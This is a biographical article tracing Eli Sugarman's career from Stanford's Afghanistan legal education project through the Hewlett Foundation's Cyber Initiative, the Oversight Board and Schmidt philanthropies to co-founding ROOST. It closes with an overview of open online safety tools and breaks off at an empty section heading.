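# Eli Sugarman's career: from the Hewlett Cyber Initiative to AI security grantmaking

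## Education, the State Department and work on Afghanistan, to 2014

Eli Sugarman is an American lawyer and former State Department officer who has spent most of his career since about 2015 directing foundation money to cybersecurity, online safety and, most recently, the security risks of AI. Since April 2025 he has been Director of Special Projects at the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a private grantmaker in California. The foundation described the appointment as a return because he had previously led its Cyber Initiative, a time-limited programme of cyber policy grants. Before these jobs, as a law student, he helped write a textbook for a university in Kabul, which is the best documented part of his early career.

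A private foundation usually draws its money from one endowment, while a public charity has to keep raising money. US tax law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5 percent of their investment assets each year, and much of that goes as grants to universities, think tanks and other nonprofits. The board picks the broad subjects and sets the budgets. A program officer works within one of those subjects, looking for organisations worth funding, agreeing with them what the money is for, writing a recommendation and following the work after the grant is made. The president or the board approves the grant, and the grantee runs its own project. But presidents and boards mostly see the proposals that officers bring them, so officers do much of the choosing.

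### Degrees and the State Department

Sugarman comes from San Diego and earned a BA in international relations at Middlebury College in Vermont. He graduated summa cum laude, according to *Eli Sugarman*, a profile on the website of the American University of Iraq, Sulaimani. Neither that profile nor the Hewlett Foundation's biographies give the year he graduated. Stanford Law School's *Legal Education in Afghanistan* (2008) and The Stanford Daily's *Law School’s Afghanistan Legal Education Project wins State Department grant* (2010) both put him in the law school's class of 2009, so he started the three-year degree in 2006.

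Sugarman wrote for the news site Mic in 2012 and 2013. His contributor page there, *Eli Sugarman*, lists him as a former foreign affairs officer in two State Department bureaus but gives no dates for either job. Foreign affairs officers are civil-service specialists rather than diplomats who rotate through embassies. One of the bureaus, Political-Military Affairs, is the department's link to the Pentagon and handles arms sales, military aid and the agreements under which US forces operate abroad. The other, International Security and Nonproliferation, works against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that carry them. The department created it in September 2005 by merging two older bureaus, so if Sugarman worked there before law school, it was for about a year at most.

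The Mic text, which he probably supplied himself, is the only source for the names of the two bureaus. An older staff biography, the Hewlett Foundation's *Eli Sugarman*, gives the same job title and a focus on "international security issues", again without dates. He most likely supplied that text too.

### The Afghanistan Legal Education Project

The project began in 2007 with Alexander Benard, a student a year ahead of Sugarman at Stanford. Benard has family from Afghanistan, and his father, Zalmay Khalilzad, had been US ambassador there. Benard asked a friend on the board of the American University of Afghanistan whether its law programme could use some help. The English-language university had opened in Kabul the year before and had no law programme. After two introductions, Benard spoke to the university's president, who had just heard from the Afghan Supreme Court that he needed one.

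In Stanford Law School's 2008 account, Sugarman first appears when he and Benard took a research proposal to the dean, Larry Kramer. They got Erik Jensen, a lecturer who works on the rule of law in post-conflict countries, to advise them. (Kramer left in 2012 to become president of the Hewlett Foundation, which later hired Sugarman.) By 2011 the school was giving a simpler account in its *Legal Education in Afghanistan Video*, in which the two founders make the first approach together. The 2008 account is more detailed and closer to the events, so most likely Benard had the idea and Sugarman was a full partner from the proposal on.

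According to a 2007 report by the United Nations and the Afghan government, Afghanistan had 236 lawyers licensed to represent clients in court, one for every 128,000 people. Its law faculties were using curricula that predated the 2004 constitution. The two founders recruited three more students, including a former Marine officer who had served in the country, and the group spent months collecting material on Afghan law, politics and history. In March 2008 they presented a draft textbook to outside experts and Stanford professors at a two-day symposium. They also spent five days in Kabul, where they met the chief justice, the police chief and senior staff at two ministries. Sugarman told the school's magazine about the bullet holes and open sewers, but also about "a desire to change" that he found there.

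The first course opened on 20 August 2008 with 35 students. Its teacher was Mohammad Haroon Mutasem, a 25-year-old Kabul University professor whom Benard and Sugarman had met while he was finishing a master's degree in Seattle. More than fifty students enrolled that academic year, and their comments led the Stanford team to add a chapter on civil procedure to the second edition.

The third edition of *An Introduction to the Law of Afghanistan* (Sugarman, Benard and colleagues, 2011) teaches through problems. It opens by asking the reader to imagine sitting in the lower house of parliament while a colleague proposes that every judge must hold a degree from an Afghan law school. The reader has to decide whether the proposal is constitutional and where to look for the answer. In a later exercise, two men rob a third in Kabul. All three come from different towns, each with its own customary punishment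 for assault, and the student has to work out which custom could apply. The exercise is meant to show why a written criminal code is useful. Sugarman and his colleagues acknowledge that village councils, the shuras and jirgas, settle more disputes than the courts do, but they limit the book to the formal law of the state because future lawyers and officials will have to work with it.

The front matter of that edition lists Sugarman first among seven authors, and as co-founder and student co-director from 2007 to 2009, but doesn't say who wrote which chapters. He is also listed first on the title page of the second edition of a companion volume, *An Introduction to the Criminal Law of Afghanistan* (Sugarman, Lloyd and colleagues, 2012), which gives 2008 as the start of his term as co-director. The longer term fits better with the events of early 2008. Both editions came out after he had left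 Stanford, and they probably carry his name for work he did as a student. According to Idealist's *Afghanistan Legal Education Project*, the team revised the introductory book and drafted two more in 2008–09. The fourth edition of *An Introduction to the Laws of Afghanistan* (Alekseyeva, Birndorf and colleagues, 2017) has eight other authors and credits him only under "Prior Editions".

The project, which five students had started, received its large grants after Sugarman's time there. In 2008 it ran entirely on private donations. The State Department gave it $1.3 million in autumn 2010, which paid for one of five law teaching posts in Kabul as well as printing and travel. A second grant in 2012, of $7.24 million according to Stanford Law School's *The Afghanistan Legal Education Project (ALEP)*, helped turn a set of courses into a full law degree. A third, of $3 million, followed in December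 2017, bringing the federal total to about $11.5 million. About 330 Afghans had taken the project's courses by 2011. According to the law review article *Rule of Law from the Ground Up*, from about 2020, the project had published eleven textbooks, free online, and translations into Dari and Pashto were under way. Sugarman can take credit for the project's start and for its model, in which Stanford students write and Afghan professors teach. Jensen, the university in Kabul and later teams of students created the degree programme.

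### The argument for training lawyers, and how it fared

Sugarman's most substantial piece of writing from these years is a journal article with Geoffrey Swenson, who was then also working on Afghan law. *Building the Rule of Law in Afghanistan* (Swenson and Sugarman 2011) argues that foreign donors had been training the wrong people. Most programmes retrained judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers in mid-career. Hardly anyone paid attention to the students who would spend the next forty years applying the new constitution, even though lawyers learn their basic professional norms early.

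Much of the article describes how badly Afghan law schools worked, and this detail is better than the thesis. Each university had separate faculties for state law and sharia, so graduates of either one knew only about half the law they would need. A new law professor earned about $360 a month, while international organisations drew the best people away from teaching by paying good legal staff $2,000 or more. In January 2008 the faculties agreed on a common core of eleven subjects, but the next year Kabul University's sharia faculty reportedly denied having agreed. The higher education ministry had also reportedly set a minimum age of 40 for textbook authors, which kept lucrative donor contracts with senior professors and shut out younger ones with foreign training. Mutasem and nearly everyone who wrote the Stanford textbook would have been too young to qualify. Herat was the exception, with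 two faculties that taught each other's students and shared the country's only legal clinic.

Swenson and Sugarman conclude that more money would help, but that many of the worst problems came from academic infighting and ministry control. Their conclusions call for some care, because they recommend the kind of work that Sugarman's own project did, and their main informant on Kabul University was Mutasem, who taught the project's first course. They call their overview incomplete and admit that nobody knew how many lawyers were practising in Afghanistan. The idea behind the article, to pay for people and institutions first and expect better policy later, is close to what foundations call field building, which later became Sugarman's job.

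Swenson grew much more pessimistic. In *Why U.S. Efforts to Promote the Rule of Law in Afghanistan Failed* (2017), he found that American programmes had not advanced the rule of law even as spending rose sharply under President Obama, and that aid had fed corruption and impunity among officials. He recommended working with local sources of legal authority, which often lie outside the state, and insisting on credible partners at the top of government. He was judging the whole American effort, and most of it was far larger than the Stanford project. But his point about authority outside the state is relevant to the Stanford curriculum, which had set aside the village councils.

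In August 2016, attackers killed 14 people at the Kabul campus, including Naqib Ahmad Khpulwak, a former research fellow of the project. The law programme continued and grew. In spring 2021, 171 of its 312 students were women, compared with two or three in early classes, according to Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Erik Jensen on the Future of Legal Education in Afghanistan*. Jensen was already "very worried" about what would happen to women's education if the Taliban returned. The Taliban took Kabul that August. The university left the city and continued teaching online and from Qatar. In December 2022, the Taliban barred women from universities.

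Jensen had predicted that the textbooks would be a lasting contribution whatever happened. He was right in the narrow sense that Stanford still offered the fourth edition for download in May 2026, but the constitution it explains is no longer in force.

### Gryphon Partners, Iraq and early writing

From 2009 to 2014 Sugarman was senior director at Gryphon Partners, a Washington firm that advised companies and nonprofits on emerging markets. His older Hewlett Foundation biography gives the dates but not the firm's name, which comes from Mic and Hewlett's 2025 announcement. Khalilzad, whose son had earlier founded a project with Sugarman, headed the firm. Sugarman describes his work there as advice on market entry, avoiding disputes and strategic communications. None of these biographies names a client or a deal, so there is no way to judge how well he did the work.

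The Afghan project was the model for a similar one in Iraq. In an article on Stanford Law School's *Iraq Legal Education Initiative* page, Jensen recalls an evening in about 2011 when he, Khalilzad and Sugarman joined the Kurdish politician Barham Salih in Salih's kitchen in Erbil. The four drank to a new partnership between Stanford and the American University of Iraq, Sulaimani, which Salih had founded. Jensen does not explain what Sugarman contributed, and Stanford credits two other men, Paul Craft and Asos Askari, as co-founders. The Iraqi university's later profile of Sugarman suggests that he joined its board, but the text mentions no role there, and in 2025 the Hewlett Foundation named three boards on which he sat, none of them the university's.

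The Mic page is the only source for two undated fellowships, one at FRIDE, a foreign policy think tank in Madrid, and one at Stanford's centre on international conflict and negotiation. It is also the only source for his place on the boards of three small nonprofits, including the Accountability Lab, an anti-corruption group.

His articles for Mic were explainers with little of his own opinion. *5 Under-the-Radar Places American Troops Are Stationed*, from early 2013, describes deployments from Honduras to Niger. He expected more small special-operations bases near trouble spots and more small teams gathering intelligence, though he thought budget cuts might force Washington to choose among them.

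That July he wrote *A Simple Guide to How Extradition Works*, about Edward Snowden, the intelligence contractor who had leaked documents on American surveillance and was then stuck in a Moscow airport. Working from the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors, Sugarman explains that espionage is not among the crimes listed in the 1922 treaty with Venezuela, where Snowden hoped to go, though American lawyers could try to fit the theft charge under larceny. He suspects that Hong Kong let Snowden leave for political reasons and presented them as technical ones. He does not say whether Snowden should stand trial. Of the six articles on his Mic page, this is the only one that touches on surveillance and privacy, which would soon be part of his job.

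## Running the Hewlett Foundation's Cyber Initiative

Before Sugarman joined the Hewlett Foundation, other people had designed the Cyber Initiative and promised most of its first budget to three universities. The plan came from Larry Kramer, Sugarman's former law school dean and by then the foundation's president, and two colleagues. They researched it for a year, and in *A Proposed Cyber Initiative* (Garcia, Steinbach and Kramer, 2014) they asked the board for $4 million a year for five years. The money was available because a nuclear security programme was ending.

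They had found that the subject was hardly a field. Intelligence officers, campaigners, academics and engineers seldom worked together and did not share a name for it. Government officials talked about "cybersecurity", technical experts about "computer security" and many companies about "infosec". Few people had both technical knowledge and political judgement, and most interviewees could name only one or two experts they would call to test an idea. Most politicians could not follow the technical detail. One interviewee compared the situation to nuclear security before Thomas Schelling and others worked out a general way to think about deterrence. The Defense Department was reportedly spending $23 billion on cybersecurity between 2014 and 2019, but government bought weapons and defences, companies protected themselves, and almost nobody worked on long-term questions such as who should govern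 the internet.

Garcia and colleagues proposed to connect experts with each other, pay for broad analyses, fill gaps in research and persuade other foundations to join. They admitted that $4 million a year could not build a field alone, and one of the main risks they listed was that other funders might stay away.

That November the foundation added $45 million, split equally between MIT, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, for new cyber policy programmes. Schaffhauser (2014), in *Hewlett Grants $45 Million to Berkeley, MIT, Stanford for Cyber Security Policy*, reported that the foundation had already issued $20 million in grants, but that was the initiative's original budget for all five years. Together, the three university grants were more than twice that original budget. Two years later they still made up about 70 percent of the funding the foundation had approved under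 the initiative.

### Two periods in charge

Sugarman probably started in early 2015. When the Hewlett Foundation announced that he was leaving for the Oversight Board, it credited him with six years of leadership, and his successor was due to start on 1 February 2021. He had left his consulting firm in 2014, so he could have joined the foundation a few weeks before the new year, but hardly early enough to shape the university grants.

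He was a program officer for most of that period. He still had that title in a 2019 speaker biography for BSides Las Vegas, a security conference, and was director by the time he left. He therefore became director in 2019 or 2020, well after he had started running the initiative.

His successor, Kelly Born, had worked at Hewlett before and came back from Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, one of the initiative's largest grantees. Sugarman then returned for a second period. VentureBeat's undated *Eli Sugarman, Schmidt Futures* describes him as interim director while he also held a fellowship at Schmidt Futures. A Paris Peace Forum biography, also undated but probably later, omits "interim". The Packard Foundation announced on 18 January 2023 that it had hired Born, so Sugarman most likely took over again around the end of 2022. The initiative closed at the end of 2023, so his second period probably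 lasted about a year.

The foundation had awarded $67 million by the end of 2017, according to Inside Philanthropy's *It's the One Big Foundation Taking on Cybersecurity Threats* (2018). Subtracting the $45 million for the universities and a little over $2 million that went to think tanks in 2014 leaves about $20 million, which is roughly what Sugarman had to award in his first three years. That figure is a better measure of his early responsibility than the totals in his biographies.

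### Field building as a method

The Cyber Initiative focused on field building, an approach Sugarman's article on Afghan law schools had come close to recommending. It paid for university programmes, researchers, fellowships and meetings, not for campaigns to pass a particular law. The Hewlett Foundation called itself "explicitly agnostic" about what the policies should be. Its staff defined "cyber policy" broadly to include encryption, surveillance, privacy, net neutrality and internet governance as well as computer security, so a privacy group could join the field without changing what it worked on.

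In 2016 the Hewlett Foundation had the consulting firm Camber Collective review how well it was building a network of experts. The resulting report, *Evaluation of Network Building* (2016), draws on grant documents and confidential interviews with more than thirty people, about half of them grantees. Sugarman gave input on an early list of interviewees. Half of the grants that Camber looked at had not yet produced a written report, so the review had to rely mostly on opinion.

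Camber's favourite example of money well spent was a small grant of $380,000 (Camber elsewhere puts it at about $500,000) to Harvard's Berkman Center. The center used it to bring together academics, campaigners, businesspeople, intelligence officials and journalists for seven or eight hours at a time. Their report on encryption and surveillance, "Don't Panic", led to press coverage and testimony in Congress. Camber also liked fellowships that put technical people inside government. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student, spent 18 months in the Federal Communications Commission's enforcement division with Hewlett funding and thought he had more influence there than before. Others warned that single fellows would change little and that government needed a whole class of them every year.

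Interviewees were more critical of the $15 million university grants. More than half doubted the value of paying academics to influence policy, and every former policymaker among them had deep reservations about most academic work on the subject. One recalled working twenty-hour days in government and reading nothing but a few internal papers. This is good evidence that academic papers rarely reach officials, but much weaker evidence against the grants, which were also supposed to train students. Two years was too short to judge that training, and Camber made the same point about timing.

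The review reflected well on Sugarman himself. He spent much of his time introducing people to one another, and several grantees chose to name him as a "master networker". One complained that he made more introductions than they could follow up, though they felt obliged to try. The praise deserves some weight because the grantees spoke in confidence and sharply criticized other things, although they had good reason to speak well of the person who recommends their grants.

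Some of the criticism was about choices that were at least partly Sugarman's. Experts told Camber that the foundation had spread the rest of its money over too many groups, some of which were running out of funds. Others wanted it to keep money in reserve for unexpected opportunities, such as Apple's dispute with the FBI over a locked phone. The network also had a reputation for leaning left. Conservatives said that "Keys Under Doormats", an influential MIT report on encryption, had barely reached their side. Republicans had just won the White House and kept Congress.

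### The 2017 renewal

Sugarman's next step was to write a memo of strategy recommendations with Camber's help. In 2017, the foundation renewed the initiative through 2023 and reorganised it around three goals. The renewed strategy is therefore much more his work than the original, although Kramer and the board still had to approve it.

The foundation's first goal was to build a core of strong institutions. Until then, it had made what it called "spread bets" on many think tanks. Now it chose fewer and gave them larger, longer grants with fewer conditions, which also made it easier for them to respond to unexpected events. It treated four as anchors, as it had the three universities: the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the R Street Institute, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the CyberPeace Institute. It still made small grants. In September 2018, according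 to the Hewlett Foundation's *Institute for Security and Technology*, it gave a West Coast think tank $50,000 for a strategic plan. Sugarman later sat on the think tank's board.

The second goal was to build a supply of people who understood both technology and policy. The Hewlett Foundation's *Building the cyber policy talent pipeline*, an undated post from before 2021, reports nearly 60 grants to more than 20 universities since 2014. It also announces an early-career programme run with the Charles Koch Institute, part of a network of libertarian and conservative donors. That partnership and the choice of R Street, a free-market think tank, suggest that Sugarman took the complaint about a left-leaning network seriously.

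Communication was the third goal and cost the least. The foundation paid for training and other help for journalists because it believed officials and the public would learn more about encryption or hacking from a well-informed reporter than from a research paper. Journalists had told Camber in interviews that national security and business reporters wanted to cover the subject but were afraid of getting it wrong.

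Sugarman also sat on the executive board of the CyberPeace Institute, one of the four anchor think tanks. The Hewlett staff biography from his first period mentions the seat but not the grants. Born had a seat on the same board, according to the Packard Foundation, so the seat may have come with the job. Foundation staff sometimes join a grantee's board, which lets them see how it spends the money and help when it gets into difficulty. But a board member owes loyalty to the organisation, while a program officer has to be willing to recommend against its next grant, and these duties conflict most when the grantee is doing badly.

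During his second period, he also served on the board of the American University of Iraq, Sulaimani, which the university's profile of him only implied.

### Why the totals differ

Biographies of Sugarman give the initiative's size as $65 million, $130 million or $160 million, depending on their date. The $65 million figure is the original $20 million plus the $45 million for the universities. The $130 million figure dates from the renewal, after which the foundation spoke of more than $132 million over ten years. However, Inside Philanthropy put the new commitment at $50 million, which would bring the total to only $115 million. The $160 million figure appears in biographies from his second period and on his current staff page.

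The initiative spent $163.6 million in total, according to Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023). It made 344 grants worth $157 million, including some to strengthen grantees' management. The other $6.6 million paid for 74 contracts, under which the foundation bought work directly. The total was about $30 million above the figure given at the renewal, and late grants of $5–6 million each to four colleges and universities probably explain much of the increase.

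The grants averaged about $456,000. Without the three large university grants, the average falls to about $330,000, closer to the Harvard grant that Camber had admired. The $45 million that Sugarman inherited made up a little under 30 percent of the grant money. Since Born ran the initiative for roughly two of the remaining years, no single figure shows how much Sugarman directed.

### His public case for philanthropy

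Sugarman made his argument to a technical audience at Enigma, a security conference in Oakland, on 31 January 2017. In the abstract of his talk, *Why Philanthropy Is Critical for Cybersecurity* (2017), he describes a structural gap in funding. Government and industry spend large sums on security, but they have to keep responding to the latest break-in, which leaves almost nothing for long-term policy in the public interest. A foundation has no customers to protect and no emergency to respond to, so it can fund work that will take ten years. He also describes philanthropy as potentially neutral, free of profit, politics and self-interest.

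The point about time horizons is convincing and matches what Garcia and colleagues had heard from officials in 2013 and 2014. His claim that long-term funding was "practically non-existent" was slightly overstated, because Robert and Renee Belfer had given Harvard $15 million for a cybersecurity project. Even so, a year after the talk, Inside Philanthropy still regarded Hewlett as the only big foundation in the field.

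The claim of neutrality is harder to accept. Two months earlier, Camber had told the foundation that many officials saw its network as left-of-centre and distrusted the advice. A foundation can have no stake in an outcome and still choose grantees who mostly agree with each other. Nearly the same wording about neutrality appears on Hewlett's strategy page, so Sugarman was giving the foundation's position at least as much as his own.

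He also wrote about surveillance, data privacy and internet governance, and contributed to Lawfare, a site on law and national security. In an interview probably from 2018, Roya Pakzad asked him about uses of AI in cybersecurity, and he said that artificial intelligence and automation would "change the world in many ways". He spoke about defence, saying that an organisation has so many weak points that an intruder will probably find one, so it has to detect intruders and keep them away from sensitive data. He did not mention in his answer the risks that AI systems themselves create, which became a main subject of his 2026 programme.

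### The 2023 evaluation and the question of credit

The foundation hired Informing Change in summer 2022 to assess the whole initiative. The firm reviewed internal memos and earlier studies, used survey data that Camber had collected, and interviewed foundation staff, consultants, other funders and a sample of grantees. It finished in October 2023, when Sugarman was probably back in charge.

Informing Change concluded that the field was stronger and better connected than in 2014, and that Hewlett had contributed a good deal to this. More students were enrolling in cyber programmes at the universities it had funded, and other universities had started their own. Journalists covered the subject better. Some researchers at the think tanks had moved into government jobs. Grantees liked having money they could spend as they saw fit, and one said it would never have entered the field without Hewlett.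 The firm was more cautious about claiming influence on policy, because much of the advice is given in private conversation and leaves no record.

Its criticisms were mild in tone, but some matter a great deal. Some interviewees thought that Hewlett's large early grants had discouraged other foundations, because a field with such a rich funder did not seem to need them, and that Hewlett should have approached them as partners from the start. Attracting other funders was one of the initiative's four original aims, and the one where it most clearly fell short. Sugarman inherited the grants that may have discouraged other funders, but he also had several years to look for partners. When the foundation renewed the initiative, Kramer still said that it "would love more company".

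This failure made Hewlett's exit harder. Informing Change expected the university programmes to survive, since universities have their own students and budgets, but could not tell whether the think tanks would find enough money once Hewlett left. Demand for cyber policy graduates was still low, and the long-standing divide between technical and policy experts was smaller but still there.

The foundation was also late to support colleges that mainly serve minority students. Florida A&M University, Florida International University, Spelman College and Turtle Mountain Community College received their grants only in 2022 and 2023. Earlier grantees had received years of introductions and advice along with their money, but these colleges had almost no time to receive either. Born was director for at least part of this final round, but most of the delay occurred during Sugarman's first period.

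All of this comes from a study that the foundation commissioned, and most of the people with an opinion on the initiative had received its money, given money alongside it or worked for it. The study didn't compare cyber policy with a similar field that had no such funder. Cyber policy would have grown anyway after the Snowden leaks, the theft of Democratic Party emails in 2016 and a string of large attacks on companies. The interviews are good evidence that grantees found Hewlett useful and easy to work with, but they can't show how much smaller the field would have been without it.

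Some of the other closing studies have the same weakness. The Hewlett Foundation's *Covering Cyber* page lists a comparison of 17 cybersecurity degree programmes, all at grantee institutions. Researchers at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, which received one of the $15 million grants, wrote it. Scholars at George Washington University studied changes in media coverage, which is at least a record of the field that doesn't depend on grantees' opinions.

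The Hewlett Foundation's *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative* asks whether the foundation's grants created the surge of interest in cyber policy or merely benefited from it. It answers that "we did both", while conceding that this is difficult to prove. That answer is sensible, but the statement also calls the initiative "indispensable" and overstates the evaluation's findings to support the claim. The evaluator, Informing Change, had written that the evidence strongly supported grantees' view that Hewlett had "significant impacts". The foundation paraphrased this as a "unique and critical role". It also predicted that what it had built would "persist and thrive" after it left, although its evaluators had just said that they could not tell whether the think tanks would have the money.

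## The Oversight Board, the Schmidt organisations and ROOST

Between his two periods at the Cyber Initiative, Sugarman worked for the Oversight Board, an independent body Facebook set up to rule on hard content decisions. He joined its staff around the end of January 2021, just as it published its first rulings, and managed people who dealt with individual posts. This work is part of trust and safety, the industry's term for finding harmful content and conduct on a platform and deciding what to do about it.

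### How the Oversight Board decides a case

Meta, as Facebook renamed itself later that year, decides what to remove from Facebook and Instagram and hears the first appeals itself. Users who lose those appeals can go to the board, and Meta can also refer cases. The Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* describes how the board then handles a case. A committee of board members picks the case, which goes to a panel of five. The board posts a summary online and invites public comments. The panel then considers whether the post broke Meta's rules and whether removing it was compatible with international human rights standards. To judge compatibility, it asks whether the rule was clear enough for users to follow, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether removal was the least intrusive way of achieving that aim. A majority of all the board's members must approve the ruling, and Meta then has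 seven days to carry it out. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies. Meta must respond to these recommendations but can reject them.

From October 2020 to December 2021, users and Meta submitted about 1.15 million cases to the board. The board published 20 rulings, 14 of them against Meta. It tried to choose cases that represented many others. For example, Meta had removed many posts that mentioned Nazi figures without praising them, so the board took up one. Meta conceded it had been wrong in 51 of the 130 cases the board shortlisted, so some users probably got their posts back without a ruling.

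Sugarman had no vote on any of this, because the board's members make the rulings. Its staff help them select cases, organise their meetings and support the rest of their work. While he was there, on 5 May 2021, the members upheld Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook and Instagram but criticised Meta for making it indefinite. According to his Aspen Digital biography, Sugarman "led the trust and safety teams". The board was receiving about 2,650 cases a day, and his teams probably did much of the sorting before members saw any of them, though none of his biographies describes the work in detail. Meta itself moderates Facebook and Instagram, although Sugarman's profile on The Org, a site that collects company staff lists, could give the impression that he ran that work.

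His biographies also differ on his title. The American University of Iraq's profile lists him as content director in the board's administration, while Aspen Digital, VentureBeat and the Paris Peace Forum list him as vice president of content. He may have been promoted from director to vice president, but the titles could also be two names for one job, since all four texts date from after he left and none dates either title. He had left by about the end of 2022, after less than two years at the board. The Iraqi university and Aspen Digital profiles both describe him as a fellow at Schmidt Futures and don't mention his return to Hewlett, which began around then.

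Critics have long doubted that the board can be independent of Meta. Platformer's *How Facebook undercut the Oversight Board* lists the reasons: Meta pays for the board, picked its founding members and controls its access to user data by contract. The money goes through a trust that Meta cannot revoke, but the company still decides whether to add money to it. Meta has now funded the board through 2028, co-chair Carozza reports in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*. In the board's first year, Meta obeyed every ruling, including the 14 it lost, but it was not fully open with the board about cross-check, its separate review system for posts by prominent users.

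### Two Schmidt fellowships and his views on moderation

Sugarman next worked for Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation founded by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt. He was first a fellow in its Talent Ventures group and then a senior fellow, working on content moderation, cybersecurity and internet policy. He kept the fellowship while he ran the Cyber Initiative for the second time. By April 2024 he had moved to the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), another Schmidt philanthropy, which works on technology and national security. He managed grants there and advised on subjects including AI and platform regulation. He stayed until Hewlett rehired him in April 2025.

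The most visible product of the Schmidt Futures period is the Atlantic Council's *Scaling Trust on the Web* (2023), a long report by a task force that began forming in December 2022. Kat Duffy ran the project. Techdirt's *Important And Needed New Report* thanks Sugarman for helping to put it together and for making it possible through Hewlett and Schmidt Futures.

The Atlantic Council's *Scaling Trust on the Web Annex 2* (2023) became the argument for his next project. It describes a market failure in which a platform may spend too little on preventing harmful content because it doesn't bear all the social costs of the content it carries. The annex examines open tools as a remedy and considers where philanthropy should invest in them. Its definition of "open" is broad enough to include shared services built on proprietary software, provided that many platforms can use them.

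Sugarman expressed some sympathy for the largest platforms in an interview on 23 April 2024, Project Liberty's *5 insights on the future of Trust & Safety*. He said that their safety systems, built when the platforms were much smaller, have begun to break, and that people who want to get around the rules will always find ways. He thinks governments may be best placed to change these companies, through regulation. He thinks foundations should fund small and midsize platforms, where the whole safety team may be two or three part-time volunteers and there is still time to design for growth.

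He also wants platforms to pay less attention to single posts and more to the accounts behind them, checking when an account was created, how many similar ones exist and whether they are acting together. Otherwise, in his view, moderation is "an endless game of whack-a-mole". This approach makes sense for spam and coordinated disinformation. It helps less with images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal whoever posts them and became the first priority of the organisation he later helped found.

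He wanted funders to help shape the new regulations, and he noticed that small platforms were hurrying to prepare because they expected regulators to target them next. Techdirt's *To Foster Competition In Social Media, Invest In Open Source* points out that each new safety law makes it harder for a small service to enter the market, unless somebody makes compliance tools cheap. The interview's business case for safety is weaker. It presents Reddit's stock market listing, a month earlier, as proof that good moderation pays, but investors had plenty of other reasons to buy Reddit shares.

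Much of his plan came from the Cyber Initiative. He called for university centres and a supply of trained people, and hoped the field would grow as cybersecurity had, with billions of dollars invested every year. His proposal to build and maintain software was new.

### The founding of ROOST

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a nonprofit that makes free safety software. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer* (2025) illustrates the need for it with Smyte, a startup that scanned posts for abuse and spam for other companies. Twitter bought Smyte in 2018 and reportedly cut off its customers half an hour after announcing the deal. One customer, the chat service Discord, had to build a replacement, even though Snap, Reddit and others had already built the same things privately. Large platforms can afford to build their own tools, but the small social network Bluesky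 has put the cost of matching them at "hundreds of tools and millions of dollars".

By the time Techdirt argued for open tools, Discord wanted to release its rules engine for anyone to use but was looking for an organisation to maintain it. ROOST, which grew out of a project at Columbia University, became that organisation. Camille François, who teaches at Columbia, became its president, and Juliet Shen, who had built safety products at Snap, Grindr and Google, became head of product.

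ROOST launched in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris. François's *Launching ROOST* puts its funding at $28 million, while Platformer puts it at $27 million. The founding companies were Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox. The philanthropic founders were the AI Collaborative, the Knight and Patrick J. McGovern foundations, the Project Liberty Institute and a group of Schmidt organisations that included SCSP. François doesn't break down the total by donor.

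Sugarman's current Hewlett staff page describes him as a co-founder of ROOST, while Hewlett's 2025 announcement credited him only with helping to incubate and launch it while at SCSP. François wrote that the launch would not have been possible without Sugarman and Shen. She also thanked Eric Schmidt for his early support and Schmidt's staff for helping to turn the Columbia project into a nonprofit within months. Sugarman probably contributed organising and fundraising, since François and Shen had the technical background and he worked for one of the main donors. It seems fair to call him a co-founder, as long as it is clear that there were several.

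He began as vice-chair of the board. By June 2026, ROOST's *Meet Our Team* listed him as co-chair with Clint Smith, Discord's chief legal officer. ROOST later announced three more directors, including the journalist Maria Ressa. It has not announced Sugarman's departure in any post up to November 2026, and his Hewlett page still lists his board seat, so he most likely remains co-chair.

### How the tools handle a harmful post

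Osprey, the rules engine that came out of Discord, could help a small chat service stop someone from opening an account and uploading an image of child sexual abuse. It checks each event on a platform, such as a new account or an upload, against conditions that the platform's staff have written, and acts at once if they match. This allows the attention to behaviour that Sugarman had asked for. For example, one rule might stop uploads from any account less than an hour old that has already messaged fifty strangers.

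Other software examines the image itself. It computes a perceptual hash, a short code based on how a picture looks, and compares the code with those of known abuse images. A slightly cropped or recoloured copy should still match. A new image has nothing to match, so a classifier has to estimate from the picture alone how likely it is to show abuse. Google offers one free, and OpenAI released another on 16 November 2026, announcing it in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse with new tools*.

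The image then goes to Coop, ROOST's review console, where a moderator reviews it. Coop includes features meant to make this work less distressing. If the moderator confirms that the image shows abuse, Coop can send a report to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States. Access to OpenAI's classifier also requires review and reporting. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls Coop the only free tool that provides both.

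Most harmful posts are less clear-cut, because the same words can be an insult in one community and a joke in another. ROOST supplies the software and lets each platform write its own rules, which also keeps ROOST out of the political fight over what people may say online. Simple word filters apply such rules badly. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, recall that in 1996 residents of Scunthorpe in England could not sign up for AOL because their town's name contains an obscene word.

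Newer AI models take the platform's written policy as input and judge a post against it, so staff can change the policy without training a new model. ROOST worked with OpenAI for months on one of these, gpt-oss-safeguard, which they released in October 2025. It is an open version of a component that OpenAI uses in its own safety systems, and anyone can download it. That December the two organisations and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, held a hackathon centred on it. ROOST's library of open safety models has since grown to include several from Roblox and one from the French company Mistral. PolicyLM, a small model from the startup Musubi, scores a post between 0 and 1 in several categories at once and is fast enough for live chat.

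All of this is safety software for online platforms. Some of it uses AI, and some of it, such as a suicide-prevention filter from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, screens conversations with chatbots. It is not research on making AI systems themselves safe. A filter can block a chatbot's harmful answer, but it doesn't change the model that produced it.

### Releases and adoption

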